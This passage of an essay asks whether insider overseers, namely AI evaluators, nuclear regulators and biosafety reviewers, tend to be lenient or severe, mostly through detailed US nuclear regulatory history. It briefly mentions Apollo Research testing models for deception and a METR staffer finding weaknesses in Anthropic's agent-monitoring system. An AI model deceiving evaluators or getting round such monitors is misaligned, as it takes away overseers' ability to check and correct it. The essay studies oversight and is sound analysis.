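# Insiders as Overseers: What Nuclear Power, Virology and Climate Science Suggest About Whether AI Evaluators Are Lenient or Severe

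## What makes an overseer lenient or severe

An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a company's AI model or reviews the company's claims about the model's safety. Evaluators concentrate on frontier models, the most capable of their day, and on a few abilities that could do harm on a vast scale, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Many of their staff come from the same professional circles as the people who build the models, and many on both sides believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It is hard to guess how that shared belief affects an evaluator's judgment. Someone who fears a catastrophe may fail models that deserve to pass, but may also go easy on a developer whose staff have the same fear, because they seem likely to take care.

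Whether evaluators are lenient or severe now matters in practice, because governments and companies have begun to rely on outside testers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the new American laws. Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, Connecticut will approve up to five verification bodies in a pilot, and California will let such bodies earn a state designation but will not require developers to use them. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues add that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff. They cite a warning by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva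 that friendships and shared ideas about AI risk could produce a "monoculture" and weaken scrutiny of evaluators' methods and findings. Weaker scrutiny could let through exaggerated alarm or false reassurance.

For decades, other fields have relied on insiders to judge risks. Nuclear engineers have regulated reactors, life scientists have reviewed dangerous virus experiments, and climate scientists have told governments how dangerous climate change is. Critics have accused the reactor regulators of being both too lenient and too strict, the virus reviewers mostly of being too lenient, and the climate scientists of alarmism.

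### Believing in a technology and fearing a harm

A mission-committed insider is an overseer who comes from the field under oversight and believes in its purpose. Such a person can hold two attitudes that are easily confused. Commitment to the activity is the belief that the technology or research is valuable and should go ahead. Shared concern is worry, held by both overseer and overseen, about a harm such as a pandemic or an AI catastrophe. A reactor engineer can think that the world needs nuclear power and also worry about meltdowns, while an anti-nuclear campaigner has the worry without the commitment. Some people who fear AI want to build it carefully and others want nobody to build it, so an observer who knows that an evaluator is worried still knows little about whether the evaluator wants the next model released.

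Dependence is an overseer's need for something that the overseen controls, such as access, funds or a future job. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that assessors who need the next model may feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that would make them lose their access. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls it "evaluator capture" when an evaluator's revenue comes from the companies it evaluates. An accountant with no opinion about AI would feel all of these pressures, and a worried expert with an independent income and guaranteed access might be biased without them. Belief and dependence are hard to study separately in real overseers because they usually occur in the same people.

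Outsiders often lack the facts to tell a lenient overseer from a severe one. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI systems, from both developers and outside bodies. Of these, 12 described the evaluators' expertise but only 3 described their background, and most left out conflicts of interest.

### Two kinds of capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss (2014) argue that capture exists only where regulation repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and where the industry intends and causes that shift. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to say what the public interest was, in a form that others could show to be wrong, and then demonstrate both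 the shift and the industry's role in it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or with a wholly new regulator, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation. They think people diagnose capture far too readily after a disaster. They compare the evidence critics usually offer to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father is murdered, which would justify questioning the son but not convicting him.

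Money and jobs are the usual suspects. The legal scholar James Kwak thinks that they leave out a good deal. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asked why American bank regulators had so often sided with banks before the crash of 2007–2009, when many of them seem to have sincerely believed that lighter rules were good for the public. His answer, cultural capture, works through three channels:

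- Identity. Regulators lean towards positions held by people they see as their own kind. In one experiment, participants whom researchers had sorted into arbitrary groups gave more money to members of their own group and punished them less. Officer trainees in the Swiss army, assigned to platoons at random, trusted their own platoon more than others.
- Status. Regulators lean towards people they look up to. In a bargaining game, players offered more money to people with the label "star", which the experimenters had in effect handed out at random.
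- Relationships. Regulators lean towards people they know and will meet again. Supermarket cashiers worked faster when quick colleagues sat behind them and could watch, but only if they often shared shifts.

Kwak tells a story from 2010, when staff of the new American consumer finance bureau visited a large bank. An employee of the agency that regulated the bank was also there. When an executive mistook him for one of the visitors and introduced himself, the man replied, "No, I'm one of you."

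The experiments show that these pulls exist among students, soldiers and cashiers when the stakes are small. They don't show how strong the pulls are on an official deciding a case with lawyers on both sides, and Kwak grants that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture determined a policy. Kwak's later post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), also concedes that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them, and that good data on regulators' social lives are scarce. So a shared background is a reason to look for bias, but the evidence of bias has to come from the decisions themselves.

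### Who judges what

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work in 1975, after Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had both promoted nuclear power and licensed it. *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, by Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power and reform of its regulation, describes the NRC's design. Only the five commissioners can issue a reactor licence, on advice from their staff and a standing committee of technical experts. The agency's mission combines concern for adequate protection of the public with a commitment to making the most of nuclear technology.

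In biology, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on research that someone could misuse. Many of its members are working life scientists, and it only makes recommendations. Some of the research that concerns the government is gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as easier spread. Under the P3CO framework, adopted in 2017, the US health department sends certain proposals for this research to a panel of officials before funding them.

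The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body whose volunteer scientists assess published climate research for governments. It does not license or forbid any activity.

AI evaluators are newer and mostly work by agreement with the developers. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an American non-profit, tests how far AI systems can act on their own. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British organisation, looks mainly for deception by models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities and for flaws in their safeguards.

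The IPCC differs from the other cases because it judges a hazard, while the others judge a reactor operator, a laboratory or an AI developer. Climate scientists assess one another's papers, but their colleagues aren't the source of the danger, and no IPCC author has to decide whether to believe a power company's promise to be careful. The climate record is therefore evidence about whether worried experts exaggerate a risk, but not about whether a worried overseer trusts a worried developer.

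### Errors that people see and errors that they don't

An overseer is lenient if they approve more than the evidence available at the time warranted, and severe if they reject more than it warranted. The standard is the evidence at the time because a good decision can still turn out badly. Even Kwak, who is critical of the bank regulators, grants that a bad outcome does not prove a bad policy, since policies only change the odds.

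Suppose that 100 designs come up for review, and that 10 of them are unsafe. Two reviewers judge all of them.

| | Unsafe, rejected | Unsafe, approved | Safe, rejected | Safe, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 4 | 6 | 2 | 88 |
| Reviewer B | 9 | 1 | 21 | 69 |

A makes 8 mistakes and B makes 22, but most people would rather live near a plant that B had approved, because they don't weigh the two kinds of mistake equally. B approves 5 fewer unsafe designs than A and rejects 19 more safe ones, so B does less harm if approving an unsafe design is more than 3.8 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. Below that ratio, A does less harm. Calling either reviewer lenient or severe requires a view, stated or not, of how bad each kind of mistake is. This is why Carpenter and Moss want accusers to spell out the public interest first.

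Wrongly approving a design is also easier to detect than wrongly refusing one. One of A's 6 misses may become a well-known disaster, but nobody builds the 21 safe designs that B refused, so nobody learns that they were safe. A historian who collects accidents could find at most 7 mistakes, 6 of them A's, and none of the 23 good designs that the two reviewers refused. Studying famous failures therefore makes overseers look lenient, even in a field where most of their errors are needless refusals. Studying cancelled projects makes them look severe, and this bias is harder to correct because high interest rates and bad management also end projects.

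Luck also makes it harder to tell a lenient overseer from a careful one. If each unsafe design has a one in ten chance of ever causing an accident, A has a 53% chance of never seeing one, and B, the careful one, has a 10% chance of seeing one. An accident is evidence of leniency, since it is nearly five times as likely to happen to A, but a clean record at A's agency would mean little. Hindsight can also make an approval look worse than it was. When a plant fails and an inquiry finds an engineer's memo warning of exactly that fault, the approval looks reckless. But inquiries rarely open the files of plants that worked, so they usually don't learn how many of the 88 safe designs that A approved had a similar memo. If 40 did, the memo was weak evidence when A read it.

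Rejecting more unsafe designs than A doesn't by itself make B the better judge, because anyone can catch more by rejecting more. Rejecting 30 designs at random would catch 3 unsafe ones on average. Psychologists use a measure called d′ to separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm. It is z(share of unsafe designs rejected) − z(share of safe designs rejected), where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. For A it is z(0.40) − z(0.022), about 1.76, and for B it is z(0.90) − z(0.233), about 2.01. If A had caught one more unsafe design, the two would have tied, so nearly all the difference between them is in how readily they reject designs. (The measure assumes that the warning signs from safe and unsafe designs follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true in real cases.) A reviewer who rejected 9 unsafe designs, as B did, and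 only 2 safe ones, as A did, would score 3.29 and be a better judge than either.

Years in a field may make an overseer better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones, because an insider knows where designs fail and which claims are empty. That experience may also raise or lower the overseer's threshold for approval. A tally of approvals and refusals reflects both effects without separating them.

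### Why shared concern might make an overseer harsh

The argument that overseers will be severe has four premises. First, people who take a job guarding against a harm are disproportionately people who fear it. Kwak notes that hardly anyone used to become a bank regulator in order to protect consumers, whereas people who seek work at the US Environmental Protection Agency probably hold strong views about protecting the environment. Second, someone who greatly fears a harm will count a missed danger as far worse than a needless refusal, and so will refuse on weaker evidence. Third, people like to act as they think their group should, and a guardian who approves things readily feels like a poor guardian. Fourth, the overseer has enough discretion to act on these motives. If these premises hold, overseers will refuse more often than the evidence warrants. Carpenter and Moss allow for something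 similar when they note that activists who value safety more than the public does could in principle capture a regulator too.

The premise about selection is open to dispute. Kwak cites the legal scholars Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz, who argue that ideology influences agency staff less than careers, pride in good work and professional norms do. Overseers also differ in how much discretion they have. According to Stein, the NRC cannot refuse a licence to a reactor that meets its stated requirements, so a fearful commissioner would have to act mainly by influencing how those requirements are written. The premise about weighing errors is probably true of most worried people, but it makes them severe only if they give disaster more weight than they should. If the public has been giving it too little weight, the worried overseer is right to give it more.

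### Why it might make an overseer trusting

The opposite argument, that overseers will be lenient, starts from the same worry. Overseer and developer share training, friends and a fear that most of the world doesn't take seriously, which closely fits Kwak's channels of identity and relationships. People trust their own kind more, so a developer who talks earnestly about catastrophe seems likely to have taken precautions, and the overseer accepts assurances that it would have questioned closely if they came from a stranger. This matters most when the facts are technical, scarce and largely supplied by the developer, because according to Kwak people then fall back on signals such as trust and prestige. The overseer ends up approving more than the evidence warrants, in good faith. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* goes further and denies that evaluation organisations are independent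 of AI companies at all. It is written from the side of those who fear extinction from AI, so people with that fear can evidently disagree about whether the evaluators are lenient.

The argument is weakest where it infers error from trust. Trust isn't bias if the facts support it. If developers who voice concern really are more careful, an overseer who gives them some credit is using good information, and one who refuses to is being severe. The argument therefore also needs to show that professed concern is a poorer guide to conduct than the overseer thinks. That is a factual question, and the answer could differ between companies. Kalkar and colleagues sensibly hold that a neutral evaluator can have views about AI, as long as those views don't settle the finding in advance.

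These arguments can both be right, because they concern different quantities. Let p be the overseer's estimate of the chance that a design is unsafe, M the harm from approving an unsafe design, and R the harm from refusing a safe one. Approving has an expected harm of pM and refusing has an expected harm of (1 − p)R, so a consistent overseer refuses whenever p is greater than R/(R + M). Concern raises M, which lowers this threshold and makes refusal more likely. Commitment to the activity raises R, which raises the threshold, while trust lowers p without changing the threshold. Both make refusal less likely.

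An overseer can reach the right verdict through two biases that cancel out. Suppose the evidence puts a design's chance of being dangerous at 8%, and the public rightly considers approving a dangerous design 9 times as bad as refusing a safe one. The design should pass, because refusal is justified only when the chance of danger exceeds 10%. An overseer who considers approving a dangerous design 19 times as bad would refuse anything above 5%, including this design. But if that overseer also trusts the developer, and so estimates the danger at 4%, the design passes. The same overseer would refuse an identical design from an outside developer if they estimated its danger at 8%. Detecting the biases therefore requires comparing how one overseer treats insiders and outsiders on similar evidence, which is impossible when every applicant on record belongs to the overseer's own community.

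## The case that nuclear regulators who believed in nuclear power went easy on it

That comparison can't be made for American reactors, because almost every applicant for a licence has been a power company. Critics who say that the regulators went easy on the industry rely instead on several cases in which the government's own engineers or advisers recorded a doubt about safety, their superiors went ahead anyway, and the documents later became public. These documents show what officials knew when they decided, which a charge of leniency has to establish. They are less useful for showing motive, because officials who believe in nuclear power may dismiss a doubt, but so may officials whose legal duty is to get reactors built, who know what a delay will cost the owner, or whose budget depends on a senator impatient with delays.

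### A law with two purposes

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the AEC to encourage private companies to use nuclear power and also to protect the public from its hazards. The AEC also continued to make nuclear weapons. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, Walker (2000) calls these duties in many respects incompatible. Walker, who was the NRC's official historian, traces the AEC's loss of public trust partly to the priority it gave to weapons and promotion.

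American officials hurried to build reactors because they feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead, and because they wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses. A shortage of electricity had little to do with it. Democrats on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised the AEC for Congress, pressed for a law that would make the agency build reactors itself if private firms were slow. Many AEC officials also believed in the technology. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great danger was that unnecessary regulation would kill it at birth.

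In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison asked to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it consumes. Engineers understood breeders much less well than water-cooled reactors, and the site on Lake Erie was within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that reviewed applications for the AEC, concluded that too little was known to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. While the staff were still reviewing the application, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to a congressional committee that he planned to attend the ground-breaking. In August the commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before it ran the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance said that they would not ordinarily do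 this, but that waiting might delay "a very important program" and the chances of resolving the questions were very good.

Vance's explanation fits the critics' case closely. He thought that refusing would do serious harm and that trouble was unlikely, and his advisers had just told him that the evidence could not support the second judgment. But Thomas Murray, the commissioner who voted no, also supported nuclear power. He had warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" that the United States must not lose to the Soviet Union. The advisers' report made him so uneasy that he took its contents to the chairman of the Joint Committee. Murray and the majority worked under the same Act and had much the same hopes for the technology, so neither the law nor those hopes can explain why they voted differently.

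The Joint Committee's staff then considered moving regulation to a separate agency but advised against it for the time being, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. Congress instead made the advisory committee's reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor, both against the AEC's wishes.

### The emergency cooling hearings of 1972

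A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the products of fission keep decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core within a minute or so, or the fuel will overheat and may melt. The AEC had regarded the containment building, the shell around the reactor, as the last line of defence if the fuel melted. In 1967 a task force the AEC had appointed at its advisers' urging concluded that a melted core might break out of containment. Reactors were also getting much bigger, and bigger cores produce more heat after shutdown. The public's safety now depended on emergency cooling, and engineers had very little experimental evidence that it worked.

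The AEC was slow to get that evidence. Between 1965 and 1968 it diverted or did not spend $12 million, or 8.5%, of the money that Congress had voted for reactor safety research. Much of the safety money it did spend went on future breeder reactors. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), an account from about 1974 that went online in 2019, takes the spending figures from the *Science* reporter Robert Gillette. It openly sides with the critics but quotes the hearings at length.

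In late 1970 engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho heated a model core nine inches long, let its water escape through a break, and then injected emergency water. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The model was a poor copy of a real reactor, whose core is twelve feet long, and Walker thinks the result was far from conclusive. But the computer programs that designers relied on had not predicted it. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee, and in June 1971 it hurriedly issued "interim acceptance criteria" for emergency cooling so that licensing could continue. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, every reactor then running or awaiting a licence could meet the criteria. Walker says they would have forced some plants to lower their temperatures,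 and so their power.

A small group called the Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969, attacked the criteria. By December 1971 it had half persuaded the board that was hearing the licence application for Indian Point 2, near New York. To avoid fighting the same battle over every plant, the AEC opened national hearings in January 1972. They lasted 135 days, spread over a year and a half, and the transcript ran to more than 22,000 pages. The group's main questioner, Daniel Ford, was an economist in his twenties, and its technical expert, the physicist Henry Kendall, had never worked on reactors. Most of their best evidence came from the AEC's own people:

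- Morris Rosen ran the AEC branch that assessed the performance of safety systems, and Robert Colmar was his deputy. Less than a month before the criteria came out, they told the task force that was drafting them that nobody could predict cooling well enough to provide "a clear basis for licensing". Colmar testified that reactors should run at reduced power until there were better experiments. Early in January 1972 the AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post, and Colmar asked for a transfer.
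- P. L. Rittenhouse, a metallurgist at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, studied how fuel rods fail. In tests there, the rods swelled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the maximum in the criteria, and swollen rods can block the channels that the emergency water has to flow through. The AEC cancelled the work in June 1971. When a lawyer asked Rittenhouse to support his claim that many colleagues shared his concerns, he read out 28 names.
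- William Cottrell, who directed safety research at Oak Ridge, wrote to headquarters that his staff were "not certain" the criteria gave the assurance that the AEC claimed. One of his superiors then phoned to ask for the letter back, on the ground that it was only a draft. Cottrell testified that it was not a draft.
- J. Curtis Haire managed reactor safety work for the AEC's contractor in Idaho. He testified that headquarters had made his laboratory cut nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. He later lost his post and went to "program development". Officials denied that this was a reprisal.

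Milton Shaw, the AEC's head of reactor development, ran the division that controlled the research money and edited the Idaho reports. He defended the editing by saying that reports should contain facts, not speculation. He also insisted that the criteria were sound, but when Ford asked which documents he had relied on for his written testimony, he could not name one. People in the AEC's laboratories widely believed that Shaw wanted above all to be the father of the breeder reactor.

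The objections had some effect. In December 1973 the commissioners adopted slightly stricter criteria that their regulatory staff had proposed, although every reactor manufacturer except General Electric had asked for weaker ones. Kendall called the changes largely "cosmetic", while Walker calls them small but important. In autumn 1972, the AEC had told its licensing boards to disregard the cooling question and proceed with 17 new plants. It also refused a request to shut down or reduce the power of 20 plants. In *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), reported in the Environmental Law Reporter, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal as neither arbitrary nor contrary to the agency's rules, a standard that a lenient agency could also meet.

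The engineers had shown that nobody knew whether emergency cooling would work, not that it would fail. Some of them had just lost funding for their projects, which gave them a stake in saying that more research was needed. The AEC's licensing of 17 plants during its own hearing on the question and its treatment of the people who disagreed are both better evidence of leniency than the final rule. The AEC also kept test results from Congress, which an agency confident in its evidence would have little reason to do.

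Belief in nuclear power explains little of this, because the dissenters believed in it too. Oak Ridge's director, Alvin Weinberg, had told a Senate committee in 1945 that atomic power could "cure as well as kill", and he ran a laboratory that existed largely to develop it. During the hearings he wrote to the AEC's chairman, James Schlesinger, that he distrusted elaborate calculations unchecked by full-scale experiments, and that the AEC should have involved its laboratories in drafting the criteria. When Shaw's office turned against an Oak Ridge employee, Weinberg protected the person's job by moving them to a part of the laboratory that Shaw did not control. Ford told the hearing that his role was partly to help "thorough, competent, solid engineers" say what their superiors had kept them from saying.

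Shaw was responsible for the breeder programme, which competed for money with safety tests on ordinary reactors. The regulators dealt with utilities that lost millions of dollars for every month a finished plant stood idle. Weinberg faced neither problem. So the leniency came mostly from commercial pressure and the AEC's dual role as promoter and regulator, though Shaw's commitment to the breeder probably made him more lenient than his job required.

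Some of the insiders who had doubts also preferred to keep them private. In the letter *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (January 1972), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told Schlesinger that its advice should reach the public only as written consensus reports. The chairman of the AEC's task force later admitted under questioning that the three committee members who knew most about emergency cooling had concerns about the criteria. A consensus report could have left those concerns out.

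### From the AEC to the NRC

In 1973 the AEC's new chairman, the marine biologist Dixy Lee Ray, took research on the safety of ordinary reactors away from Shaw and then demanded his resignation. Congress split the agency the following year. Critics had compared the old arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse, but Congress was also responding to President Nixon, who had asked after the Arab oil embargo for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing plants and, presumably, do it faster.

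Critics argue that the split changed little besides the name. The political scientist Robert Duffy, in an interview in Salon's *How nuclear regulators became captive to industry*, said that the same people stayed in the same building with the same mindset, and that the NRC's first official action was to adopt the AEC's regulations. Four of the first five commissioners had AEC experience, which gives the criticism some support. Walker replies that the new commission had the final say on safety, so development priorities were less likely to override it. Some of the staff who came over were also willing to object. In the NRC's early years a safety engineer, Robert Pollard, resigned in protest at the safeguards at Indian Point, a plant he called "an accident waiting to happen", according to Time's *Weighing the Evidence*. The plant's owner answered that it had run for twelve years without harming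 the public.

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the signs and turned the emergency cooling down to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and by one estimate only 14 or 15 of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine escaped. The emergency cooling worked once the operators let it. That was some comfort to those who had defended the AEC in 1972, though the hearings had been about a broken pipe and this was a small leak.

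President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It found that some of the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. According to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, it also found that the operators' training had met the NRC's standards, but that those standards were "shallow". Devanney, in *TMI Lessons*, quotes its conclusion that preventing such accidents required fundamental changes in the NRC's organisation, practices and, "above all", attitudes. He objects that the accident did no detectable radiation harm, and that the investigators simply assumed such events were intolerable.

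Kemeny's finding is the closest an official American inquiry has come to blaming belief in nuclear power. But a second failure at the NRC did not depend on wanting nuclear power to succeed. Walker reports that both the regulators and the industry assumed a serious loss of coolant would start with a break in a large pipe. The critics in 1972 had also concentrated on broken pipes. Malfunctions similar to the one at Three Mile Island had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and learned from them. An anti-nuclear engineer with the same training would probably have looked for the same accident, so this part of the leniency looks like a shared blind spot.

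After the accident, President Carter removed the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, in December 1979. Ronald Reagan reinstated him in March 1981, which observers read as a reaction to slow licensing. In 1988 the agency had to deal with the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. Its rules relied on states to cooperate in emergency planning, and neighbouring Massachusetts had refused. The NRC adopted a new rule that let it judge a plan written by the utility, reasoning that the state would surely help in a real emergency. Duffy describes this as changing the rule when the plant could not meet it, while Walker presents it as a reasonable response to governments that were trying to block plants by refusing to plan. Duffy argues more broadly that presidents and Congress get the regulator they want.

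Victor Gilinsky, one of the NRC's first five commissioners, supports his argument with an account from the 1990s (Gilinsky, 2024). He says that when the NRC's chair, Shirley Jackson, tried to apply the regulations strictly to plants with messy safety documents, the owners went to Senator Pete Domenici, who privately threatened her with a huge budget cut. Gilinsky says she then fired the staff who had caused offence and ended the public plant ratings that the owners hated. Domenici boasted about the meeting in a book and afterwards praised the agency as "solid" and "predictable". If Gilinsky's account is right, the NRC became more lenient under a chair who had wanted to be stricter, and her beliefs about nuclear power hardly mattered.

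### Davis-Besse

In 2001 inspectors were worried about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lids of some reactor vessels, because borated water can leak through a crack and corrode the steel. Davis-Besse, near Toledo, was one of 14 plants due for inspection that autumn. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group, says that cracks had already been found at every other American plant of the same kind. By its account, NRC staff prepared an order to shut the plant by 31 December, and the owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until a refuelling stop at the end of March. The NRC shelved the order and let the plant run until 16 February 2002. On 5 March workers found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, called it the most serious safety issue to confront the industry since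 Three Mile Island.

The NRC's inspector general, a watchdog inside the agency, investigated the delay. CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* reported the inspector general's finding that senior safety officials had "strong justification" to order an early shutdown. The inspector general's report of 30 December 2002 concluded that they had allowed the delay largely because they were worried about the cost to FirstEnergy. The five commissioners rejected this at once. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*, Meserve (2003), writing as chairman for all five, said that one of the inspector general's five findings was partly correct and the rest were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He described the delay as slight.

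Nobody at the NRC knew about the hole, and the decision would look much less reckless if workers had found only a few small cracks. But if the NIRS account of the other plants is right, the chance that Davis-Besse had cracks was high before anyone looked, and an inspection would have settled the question. The commissioners were also judging their own staff's conduct, while the inspector general had less to lose from an embarrassing finding. The inspector general's finding is therefore more credible than the commissioners' view, at least on the role that cost played.

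Overseers can legitimately give some weight to cost in many decisions without being captured. But the 1954 Act sets the NRC's standard as "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Staff who prepare a shutdown order on safety grounds and then relent because of the owner's finances have let commercial pressure change a safety judgment. Nothing in the dispute shows that the officials were enthusiasts for nuclear power or that sceptics in their place would have acted differently.

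According to a later report by CBS News, the auditors said that the NRC should have prevented the corrosion but failed to because its oversight "did not generate accurate information on plant conditions". Signs of the corrosion had been there for years. The NRC complained in a letter of May 2004 that the auditors' draft lacked a balanced perspective, although an internal task force had already recommended better training in inspecting for corrosion and closer review of safety culture at plants. A regulator can be lenient because it mostly sees what the owner reports, even if it has no fondness for the owner.

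### Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent inquiry under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which reported in July 2012. It called the accident man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could cut off all electricity, but the regulators had not made TEPCO do anything about it.

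The inquiry found that the companies had pressed for weaker or later requirements, which meets part of Carpenter and Moss's demand for proof that the industry intended the shift. It also found that the regulators knew less than the companies and had come to depend on their expertise. The safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as the AEC's regulatory staff had answered to commissioners who promoted it. The dependence and the dual mandate would leave little for belief in nuclear power to explain. The Japanese regulators may well have shared the ministry's faith in nuclear power, but the inquiry's evidence cannot separate the effect of that faith from the effect of the organisation.

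### Where the commissioners came from

People who think the regulators went easy on the nuclear industry often add that the regulators came from it. Geiger (2026), in *The transformation of the NRC*, checked the careers of all 42 commissioners who have served since 1975. He writes for the American Nuclear Society's magazine, which has no motive to make the NRC look captured by the industry.

| Experience before joining the commission | Share of the 42 commissioners |
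|---|---|
| Degree in a technical field | 74% |
| Federal political post or staff job | 45% |
| Worked for the NRC or AEC | 21% |
| Nuclear industry | 19% |
| Naval nuclear propulsion | 17% |

The figure for the nuclear industry is 19% in Geiger's table and 21% in his text. With 42 commissioners, that is the difference between eight people and nine. The categories overlap, so their percentages can't be added.

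About four in five NRC commissioners came from outside the companies that build and run reactors, so the premise that they came from "the industry" is mostly wrong if the term means only those companies. The premise is more accurate if the term also covers the AEC, the navy and the national laboratories. Four of the first five commissioners came from the AEC. Three of the present five have worked in industry: Matthew Marzano as a reactor operator, Ho Nieh as a vice-president at the utility Southern Nuclear, and Douglas Weaver in similar posts at the reactor companies Holtec and Westinghouse. The biggest change over time has been the rise in commissioners who had worked in federal politics, from around 20% in the early decades to 14 of the 20 since 1996.

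None of this shows what the commissioners believed or how they voted. Geiger points out that nobody has found a correlation between any of these backgrounds and performance, and that there is no objective measure of performance. The count also leaves out the staff, who review the applications and made the Davis-Besse decision.

### The NRC as an "enabling" regulator

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC to facilitate the use of civilian nuclear technology while keeping its commitment to public health and safety. This brought back a little of the 1954 arrangement, although the Energy Department is still the main promoter of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the agency to revise its regulations wholesale, with proposals due in nine months and final rules in 18. On 14 June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, whom he had earlier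 replaced as chairman. No president had dismissed a sitting commissioner before. The Supreme Court has since affirmed, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Another commissioner resigned in July, leaving three, the minimum needed to act. More than 500 of about 2,800 staff left during 2025, including the general counsel and many of the most senior technical experts.

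By the end of the year the commission was back to five members, and in January 2026 Trump made Nieh its chairman. In March the agency finished a new licensing route for advanced reactors, 21 months ahead of the legal deadline. It is also reconsidering two principles that have guided radiation protection since 1971: that any dose carries some risk, and that doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. Nieh told an American Nuclear Society conference that the NRC "will not be an impediment to nuclear deployment".

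Gilinsky had warned in February 2024, while the Act was still before Congress, that its supporters were bringing the agency under their control. Senators had just blocked the reappointment of Jeff Baran, the commissioner who leaned most towards safety. They blamed the NRC for the troubles of NuScale, a designer of small reactors, though Gilinsky thought the company's real problem was that it could not find customers. He called the agency "already-timid". In *Are pro-nuclear politics a threat to public safety?*, the journalist Peter Fairley, who interviewed past and present regulators around the world, asks whether "shovels in the ground", one of Nieh's stated goals, is a proper measure of success for a regulator. Nieh's answer to such worries is that enabling means matching the rules to the actual risks and adding flexibility where safety is maintained, and that it is "not a shortcut".

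A rule finished early isn't necessarily lenient. Many people in the industry and in Congress think the old rules were needlessly strict, and if they are right, some loosening corrects an error. The loss of senior engineers is more worrying, because it could make the agency worse at telling sound designs from unsound ones, even if it became no more willing to approve them. It also leaves fewer people inside who know enough to object, and in 1972 nearly all the useful objections came from such people.

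Politics and legislation explain most of the recent change. Nieh is very much an insider, having spent more than 20 years at the NRC, some of them as a resident inspector, before he joined the industry. But he became chairman more than a year after the ADVANCE Act passed and seven months after the executive order. A sceptic of nuclear power in the same job would have had the same instructions and would have known that Hanson had been dismissed.

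## The case that nuclear insiders were strict, even too strict

Some of the strictest overseers in the history of nuclear power were among its most devoted supporters. Admiral Hyman Rickover built the US Navy's nuclear fleet partly from inside the AEC, while the agency was lenient with the makers of civilian reactors. After Three Mile Island, the power companies set up their own inspection body, which helped to force out one utility's management. These cases are evidence about insiders. Advocates of nuclear power also complain that the NRC has held the industry back with needless rules and delays, but that complaint is mostly about the agency's incentives, which would affect anyone who worked there.

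### Rickover's reactors

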